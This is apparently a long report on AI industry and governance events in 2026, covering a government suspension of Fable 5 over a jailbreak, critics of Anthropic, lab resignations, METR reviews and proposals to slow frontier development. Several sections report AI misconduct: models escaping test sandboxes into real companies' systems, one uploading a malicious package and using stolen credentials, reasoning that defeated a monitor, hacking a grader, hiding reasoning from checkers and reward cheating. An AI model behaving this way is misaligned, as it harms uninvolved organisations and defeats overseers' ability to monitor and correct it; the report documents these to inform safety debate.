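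The order came after researchers at Amazon used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. The government's letter cited national security but did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood the concern to be a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the jailbreak method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said a demonstration had turned up only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request. Anthropic thought that if every model were recalled over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases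 would stop. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The two sides negotiated an agreement. On June 26 the government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the order. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an extra safeguard that passed some cybersecurity questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. Users complained that it now refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary coding work. Because the dispute ended in an agreement, it did not settle how far the government may go in similar cases. OpenAI also had to let the government preview its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them widely in July.

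Officials remained divided about Anthropic. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the Pentagon was standing by its ban despite remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had handled the June negotiations.

The June episode partly supports the view that a government would notice and stop a company that got too far ahead. Officials acted three days after the release, but they were responding to a product that outsiders could test. Amazon is Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor, so it had the skill to find the weakness, and it had mixed motives for reporting it. Nobody outside the company could have tested an internal model in the same way.

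### Thompson on safety as a licence

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, found Fable 5 very impressive and accepted that Anthropic's cautious release of Mythos was justified, but he criticised how the company explains itself. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), he argued that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety lets it aggressively favour its business and even challenge the US government. He asked why a company would call a model dangerous, release a version of it two months later, and then fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want.

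His explanation is partly economic. Anthropic and OpenAI have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open-source developers, mostly Chinese, soon imitate. If models become interchangeable, most of the profit will go to whoever deals directly with users. A lab in that position has strong business reasons to restrict what others can do with its models.

The argument applies even if Anthropic is sincere, and is more troubling in that case. Unlike a cynical company, one convinced of its own good intentions may not notice when it is putting profit first, because the profitable choice will often look like the safe one too.

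When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had the model give worse answers to some questions about building powerful AI models and did not tell users. It reversed the policy after researchers objected. Whatever the motive, the policy would have protected Anthropic's lead by giving competitors worse help.

Thompson's point about challenging the government is weaker. Anthropic obeyed the June order the day it arrived. In the Pentagon dispute, it turned down a contract term and went to court, as companies are entitled to do. Asking for regulation doesn't commit a company to accepting every order. But Thompson was right that the conflict would not depend on whether this model was dangerous enough, because a later one would be.

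### Bokhari on openness and competition

In July, nearly every major American AI company, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed an open letter supporting a permissive policy towards open-weight models. The letter had hundreds of signatories, but Anthropic did not sign it. Bokhari (2026) called the company the most glaring holdout in *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, an article in The American Conservative.

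Anthropic said it was worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but Bokhari suspects self-interest. The company wants mandatory safety tests and a crackdown on large-scale *distillation*, in which developers train a new model on the answers of an existing one. Both measures could hold back open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic's products. He adds that Anthropic's reliance on top-down controls makes people less secure, and that its campaign will confirm the public's suspicion that a small elite wants to monopolise the technology.

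Amodei has replied that Anthropic does not want to ban open-weight models as a category. But no developer can recall an open-weight model the way Anthropic recalled Fable 5, so a strict test before release would be harder for open-weight models to pass, even if the rule treated every developer equally.

The signatories have interests too. Nvidia, which hosts the letter on its website, sells chips to people who run open models. OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed, so they gave up little by signing. Bokhari shows that Anthropic's position would benefit its business, but does not show that this is why the company holds it.

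### Konwinski on who decides

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to treating concentration as a safety measure, though he takes the dangers of AI seriously and does not call for openness at any cost. His central complaint in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* is that a few private companies increasingly decide who may work at the frontier and which research they may do. He calls this a "permissioned frontier".

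He also discusses Anthropic's secretly degraded answers. His point is that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make, and this would hold even if the policy had been wise. He writes that "good intentions are not a governance system", while granting that many leaders of the frontier labs are thoughtful people.

Konwinski also thinks restricted access makes AI less safe. Medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because many people could look for mistakes and challenge assumptions. He argues that if AI might threaten humanity, more of the best researchers should be studying it. Yet universities that produced many of the ideas behind modern AI can hardly use the strongest systems.

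He proposes a research commons with public and charitable money, large amounts of computing power and access to the best models. It would still have less money than the largest labs and probably could not have built Mythos Preview, but its researchers could have tested the model and checked Anthropic's claims about it. They would have needed Anthropic's permission unless a law gave them access.

### Amodei's policy essay

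In June, Amodei set out his own answer to the problem of unchecked companies in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which treats Mythos Preview as proof that AI models now matter to national security. He had previously favoured transparency laws such as California's SB 53. He now wants AI regulated more like aircraft, with an authority that can keep an unsafe model off the market or order its withdrawal.

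Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified outside party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make those three dangers grow faster. The government could then block a model only because of these risks, with protections against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. Labs would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly. Later in the year, Amodei called for the leading labs to slow down together.

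Amodei's position is a direct reply to Thompson's question about why Anthropic fought the government. He wants officials to have the power to stop a release, but with rules about when they may use it. The June order had a legal basis, but Anthropic received no detailed reasons and had no chance to contest the evidence first.

He also wants limits on the government itself. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop agencies from getting around privacy protections by buying data in bulk. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. He worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and cites the East India Company as a firm that came to act like a state.

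For companies, he recommends stronger internal checks, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is the least convincing part of his answer, because OpenAI's board had similar duties in 2023 and could not enforce its decision. The outside tests he proposes would be a stronger check on what a lab releases, but they would do little about what it uses internally and would not give universities or small companies access to restricted models. Most of the essay therefore leaves Konwinski's objection unanswered.

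Amodei suggests that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and he wants democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. A lead that powerful would also be dangerous in the hands of a company. He accepts this in principle but proposes no limit on how far ahead one lab may get.

### How long the advantage lasted

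Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity began some weeks before the April 7 announcement. Nine weeks after the announcement, the public could use Fable 5, although its safeguards blocked much of the dangerous capability. According to Anthropic, by June 12 GPT-5.5 could match what the reported jailbreak had got Fable to do. That is weak evidence that OpenAI had caught up, because the flaws involved were simple and Anthropic wanted its model to look unexceptional. The government demanded a preview of GPT-5.6, which suggests that by July officials saw OpenAI's models as a comparable concern. Anthropic's lead over its closest rival therefore probably lasted a few months at most.

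Open-weight models were further behind. Epoch AI's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag in cybersecurity would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early October and early November 2026. That lag is an average across models, so an equivalent could arrive later, because Mythos Preview was unusually strong when Anthropic announced it. The estimate would give defenders roughly half a year before anyone could download a comparable model and remove its safeguards.

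How much defenders gained depends on how many of the flaws they found were fixed. Anthropic said at the launch that developers had fixed the examples it described in detail. For many others it published only a coded fingerprint, which lets it prove later that it knew of a flaw without revealing it now. Suppose, for illustration, that developers fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month. A two-month lead would let them fix 19 percent, and a seven-month lead 52 percent. Attackers can also study each fix to learn where the flaw is, then look for it on computers whose owners have not installed the fix.

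People could benefit from Mythos without having access to it, since anyone who uses OpenBSD is safer once its developers have fixed the flaw. Organisations that write their own software gained much less unless Anthropic had picked them as partners. In October, Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, through which security professionals can apply to use its strongest models with fewer restrictions. This was six months after the first partners got access, and around the time open-weight models may have been catching up.

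All eleven named partners were American, and the June order would have cut off every foreign user of the newest models. *Fable's Return and Fallout* points out that other countries now have a stronger reason to build their own frontier models. Restricting a dangerous capability to one lab and its chosen partners may therefore create more competitors, much as distrust of Google led to the founding of OpenAI.

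## Resignations, dismissals and outside reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic, July to November 2026

In the second half of 2026, most public criticism of AI labs concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. They had the two strongest public models, and in July OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Fortune (2026) noted that earlier criticism had mostly been directed at OpenAI. The attention partly reflects how much outsiders could see, because employees of both labs were willing to speak publicly and Anthropic published a good deal about its own failures.

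### Test models that reached real systems

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a zero-day vulnerability and then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets. On August 18, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

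Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

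Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real but continued the attack. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it recognised that the system was real.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and tried to find money for a phone number before using a free email provider. Fifteen real systems installed the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that such an upload would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real.

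In July, Anthropic considered what had happened closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been given false information. It withdrew that view on September 9. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points, each time editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to judge them real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

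Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. The safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three main attacks. But one of its newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led it to classify everything as unreal. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic also found a fourth intrusion, carried out in January by an early version of Opus 4.6, in transcripts its first search had missed. A much wider search then found no others as serious.

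The misconfiguration looks less important in light of a separate case, in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Better isolation would have prevented the intrusions in Anthropic's own tests, but would not have changed how the model behaves when it has internet access.

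Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. Four leading American labs therefore had similar failures within a few months of each other. Neither Anthropic's reputation for caution nor its capability lead had protected it. Anthropic cited the incidents as a reason for labs to slow down together, though it didn't blame its rivals for them.

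### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of the announcement within five days, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI.

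Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried about what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people inside the labs justify pushing on. His resignation is therefore good evidence of how the race looks to someone working in it, but not of a particular lapse at Anthropic.

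Two senior colleagues who stayed at the company backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, but stressed that this was his personal view. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger considers current models low-risk, so his estimate is about future systems. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

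After an employee, Jacob, accused Anthropic of irresponsibility, chief executive Dario Amodei replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He also set out a plan for Anthropic to keep building. As paddo observed, the two men mostly agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do.

The day before Coxon's posts, OpenAI's top scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* described the labs' position as a trap. Everyone involved seems to believe in the risk, but nobody thinks they can stop alone, which was also Anthropic's reason in February for dropping its promise to pause.

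Coxon mainly urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions. A commentator in Fortune (2026) credited him with giving up his Anthropic shares but thought his message could have achieved more. Other people had to give the public practical advice, such as calling legislators.

### Robinson, three dismissals and Bengio's call

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit as well. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's criticism is especially relevant to outsiders because they rely on reports like the ones he worked on to learn how a company tested its models.

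On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he considered talking to METR part of his job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

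Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work. Judging between them would require seeing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. Even if OpenAI applied its rules fairly, other employees may now be more hesitant to give evaluators awkward information. This is the reason AI company staff gave in the 2024 open letter when they asked for protected ways to take concerns to independent experts.

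The day before the announcement, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a signatory of the 2023 pause letter, had published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that misalignment in the models it had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe. It says the models probably can't do much that its tests have missed, and that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm. It thinks a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all its behaviour without anyone having noticed. If a model is misaligned only in certain situations, Anthropic says, monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe. The company lists weaknesses in this argument, including the possibility that its models recognise tests more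 often than it believes. Coxon told Mills that such recognition was now "just a daily fact" of working with the models.

METR assigned three people to review this case. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on October 20 that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

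A conclusion that depends on models' limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. If METR is right, Anthropic's safeguards will have to improve quickly enough to replace the protection it now gets from its models' limits. The leading lab also faces this problem first, so it can't learn from another company's experience.

Two other reviews concern the danger that AI could automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which the company counted a missing answer as a "no". In November, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk had still been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the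 company's early warning threshold.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company for disclosing so much but was alarmed by some of the contents, including two incidents that nobody outside Anthropic would have known to ask about. In one, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In the other, a training run for a production model included direct training on misaligned behaviour.

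### What outsiders can learn about internal models

On July 15, Anthropic's most capable model was an unreleased one it called Model 2, which it considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to include it in the risk report.

A lab can also let outside evaluators test a model before release. In September, METR did unpaid testing of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November. METR (2026) found it substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It concluded that the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

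METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive internal data. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Even the people who saw all the evidence were unsure what it meant, since much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations.

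| METR's work, 2026 | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 20 | The internal version of the risk report only | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
| Research acceleration assessment, November 5 | Extensive internal data | Redact non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.2, November 9 | The model itself and some information from Anthropic | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |

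Redactions removed most of the best evidence from the review with the most access, while the review with the least access had no redactions. An outsider can therefore learn what a well-informed evaluator concluded, but often can't check the reasons. Several people have proposed having evaluators work inside labs as a remedy. Those evaluators would see more, but might face the same limits on publication.

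Rivalry adds to the secrecy here, because Anthropic said it redacted the material to keep competitors from reading it. A lab with no rivals could not give that reason, but it could find others. Outsiders can now at least compare several labs. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the same pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies.

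### Soares, Calvin and Mowshowitz on Anthropic's conduct

Nate Soares, who co-wrote a bestselling 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, has accused Anthropic of not acting on what its leaders say they believe. Hubinger's statement supports the accusation, because few companies would continue with a product that a senior employee thought had more than a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

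Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, made a similar case in October with nine examples. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them with Amodei's answers. Four concern speed: a team designing its own chips, computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on faster AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26 percent of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for labs to slow down.

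Two more criticisms concern the weakened safety policy and the separate compliance framework, which has no binding rules on internal use of models. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three matters better. The first was its statement in a letter to Congress that the test intrusions were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a claim it later walked back. The second was a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's AI systems. The third was the comment "you can't do safety from second place".

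Amodei answered by listing things that had lost Anthropic money or political favour, including its support for SB 53, its strict safeguards against biological weapons, the delay to Mythos and the dispute with the Pentagon. He also repeated his argument that the Race to the Top works best for a company at the frontier.

His list is good evidence that Anthropic's concern is sincere. Soares's charge is harder to answer, because a sincere company can still make the world more dangerous. In an invented example, the risk is 10 percent without Anthropic, and the competition it adds raises this to 12 percent. The company has done some good if its research and example then cut the risk by a fifth, to 9.6 percent, but it has done harm if they cut it by only a tenth, to 10.8 percent. Nobody has measured the real figures. Leaders who believe the first case can build AI and still act on their beliefs,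 but they are relying on an estimate that favours their own company.

Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation needs. He praises Anthropic for taking bold stands that did it real harm, but finds its safety culture inadequate, though relatively strong. He thinks Anthropic can solve the remaining problems if they mostly require competence and good intentions. If they are much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim whichever lab leads.

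### Unreleased models and the dispute over human control

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Its reporters had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

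They had two technical worries. The first was that more capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training in which labs reward a model for passing tests. The second was that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a cover story to the people checking it. The Mythos 5 intrusion had already shown how misleading reasoning could defeat a monitor, whether or not the model intended it to.

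OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work. It pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't by itself make it safe. Apollo Research had given a similar warning about internal models in 2025.

Keeping the best models internal also concentrates capability. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, with the help of a research model the company had not released. Labs can also run their models much more than customers can. Parekh calculates that one Anthropic research run produced 31 million tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write, in about 36 hours. A customer using a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about 3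 million in the same time.

The next day, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a different attack on Anthropic. Mills's sources said some Anthropic employees had come to agree that people should eventually hand some decisions over to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and OpenAI's Dean Ball called support for a handover a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles. All three work for Anthropic's competitors, though none had publicly named the company.

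Amodei has said that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI once it is clearly better at them, but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that he had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. His remarks are far from a plan to hand society over to AI. But if one lab gets far ahead, its employees' opinions about when to trust AI could matter more than anyone else's, so rivals have a fair point even when making it also helps them commercially.

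### Whether careful people should stay

In the 2013 race model, departures from the leading lab can raise the risk of disaster. If the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, the risk is 80 percent. If departures reduce the leader's capability by 0.05, its lead shrinks to 0.15 and the risk rises to 85 percent. If the same people also raise the runner-up's capability by 0.05, the risk reaches 90 percent. If both labs lose capability equally, the lead and the risk stay the same, and everyone has more time. Bengio's appeal to staff at all the frontier labs is closest to this last case, although in practice the most careful lab might lose the most people.

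The model covers only how departures affect speed, but when people leave, the company also loses their judgement. Anthropic needed people inside the company with access to the transcripts and the models to produce its September assessment, which overturned its more reassuring account from July. Hubinger and Marks could confirm Coxon's description with more authority because they still worked there. An evaluator such as METR also depends on employees who will answer its questions candidly.

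Staying also has drawbacks. Well-known safety researchers make a lab look more responsible, which helps it recruit, and their shares give them a reason to find its strategy convincing. Those who stay to restrain the lab also need to be able to object, and the October dismissals, whatever the reason for them, showed that a lab can remove such people quickly.

Whether someone should resign or stay probably depends on their work. Coxon trained more capable models, so by leaving he withdrew effort from the race to build them and gave up little direct safety work. Someone who investigates misaligned behaviour or runs the monitoring is harder to replace with an equally careful person. They have a stronger case for staying, as long as the lab acts on what they find and lets them tell outsiders about it.

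## Proposals that the leading labs slow down together, July to December 2026

Resignations slow the frontier only if many people leave several labs at once. Starting in the summer of 2026, lab leaders proposed a more direct method they called *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other labs near the frontier verifiably did the same. Most of the debate since then has been about who would set the pace and how it would be enforced.

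### Hassabis's standards body

On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The labs would likewise fund the new body, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*.

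Under Hassabis's proposal, labs would at first voluntarily share new models with the watchdog up to 30 days before release. He hoped to have it running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the watchdog could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if its tests uncovered a major risk. Because the review is tied to a release, a lab that kept its best model for its own research might never have to submit it.

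Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA and developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) also described growing support. But the arrangement that President Trump and the companies signed in September was much looser.

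### The employees' letter and OpenAI's pause

At the end of July, more than 1,300 employees of nearly a dozen AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. SmarterX lists Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

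The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not commit anyone to using them. That probably made it easier for rivals to sign. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had told White House officials about the need to pace AI as models became more capable.

By then, OpenAI had stopped some of its own work. Axios reported on July 30 that Altman said the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems had forced the company to pause training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described OpenAI's slowdown, announced on August 18, as a pause in parts of its frontier development.

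OpenAI paused development without waiting for a competitor to agree, and the visible setback was small. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, sixteen days after the August announcement, and in October that model was within a point of first place on the Intelligence Index. However, a pause in development delays later models rather than one that is nearly finished, so the setback could take months to appear. OpenAI was also repairing its own systems after a breach, which is a narrower purpose than giving the whole field more time.

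In early September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later, Bessent argued against a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### Amodei's reasons and his three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in mid-September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar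 but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could not learn from them how such behaviour arises. Current models can do both. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He would let companies keep training models in the meantime, as long as they took enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it.

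His plan had three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
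3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and alone. That step comes first because the later ones depend on it. A lab has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are slowing down too, and much of what it would need to observe happens inside their offices.

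*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Hassabis had already included a coordinated slowdown in his July plan. Approval was easy to give, though. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter in the same month he started xAI. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat bills for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

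### How much time the lead over China allows

In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and he sets a limit on how far democracies can slow down by themselves. If American companies slowed by more than their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, those projects could overtake them. Amodei expects such projects to take the alignment risks that American companies avoid and, if they succeed, to be able to dominate democracies militarily.

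A short calculation shows how tight this limit is. Suppose American labs are L months ahead and slow to a fraction f of their old speed, while Chinese labs continue at that old speed. The lead runs out after

L/(1 − f) months.

With a four-month lead, the American labs can work at half speed for eight months before the lead runs out. They make four months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain four months for safety work. At three-quarters speed the lead lasts sixteen months, and they again gain four. Whatever reduced speed they choose, the time they gain equals the lead they started with.

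Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trail the frontier by about three to ten months, depending on the estimate. Amodei hopes for a year or two. Unless the true lead is much longer than the public one, most of that time would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that hold Chinese labs back, such as export controls on chips.

The calculation may be too pessimistic, because Chinese labs partly depend on American progress. Just Security describes how distilling American models helps them stay close behind. If American labs released stronger models less often, Chinese labs would have less to copy and would probably slow down too.

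Bauschard accepts that the United States can't just stop, but he asks what China would be leading in. A country with better benchmark scores still needs factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers to build drones. A lead matters if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead might convince Beijing that it was running out of time to act, and provoke an attack on Taiwan or on the American AI effort. If so, lengthening the lead to allow more time for safety work could make such an attack more likely.

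### Objections to the plan

David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier, objected that the labs are already free to slow down. No law stops them, and OpenAI had just done it. Anthropic's answer, from its June essay, is that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society the wider deliberation it needs. This argument is stronger against long pauses than short ones. OpenAI did not visibly lose its position after its August pause, so the leading labs probably have more room to slow down on their own than they tend to admit. But Sacks's point applies only to labs acting separately, and an agreement to slow down together might be illegal.

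Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir, was among those who argued that safety rules would create an oligopoly. Compliance costs do take a larger share of revenue at small companies. If outside tests and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, but a quarter of the revenue of a company earning $200 million. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California did in SB 53, but an exemption would not help a company trying to join the leading group, the kind of company that could weaken an oligopoly. Still, a new frontier lab already has to raise billions for computing power, so another $50 million is unlikely to keep it out.

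Smaller firms worried instead that a freeze would keep the current leaders ahead. Whether it would depends on what the rule limits. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 and a follower's is 80. A ceiling of 100 stops only the leader, so the follower can catch up. If every lab has to stop where it is, the gap of 20 becomes permanent. If every lab may gain at most five points a quarter, the follower can't narrow the gap as long as the leader gains the full five.

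Amodei's essay gives these firms some reason for concern, because he writes that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But in the 2013 race model, a ceiling that let followers catch up would make the leader take fewer precautions, because its rivals would be closer.

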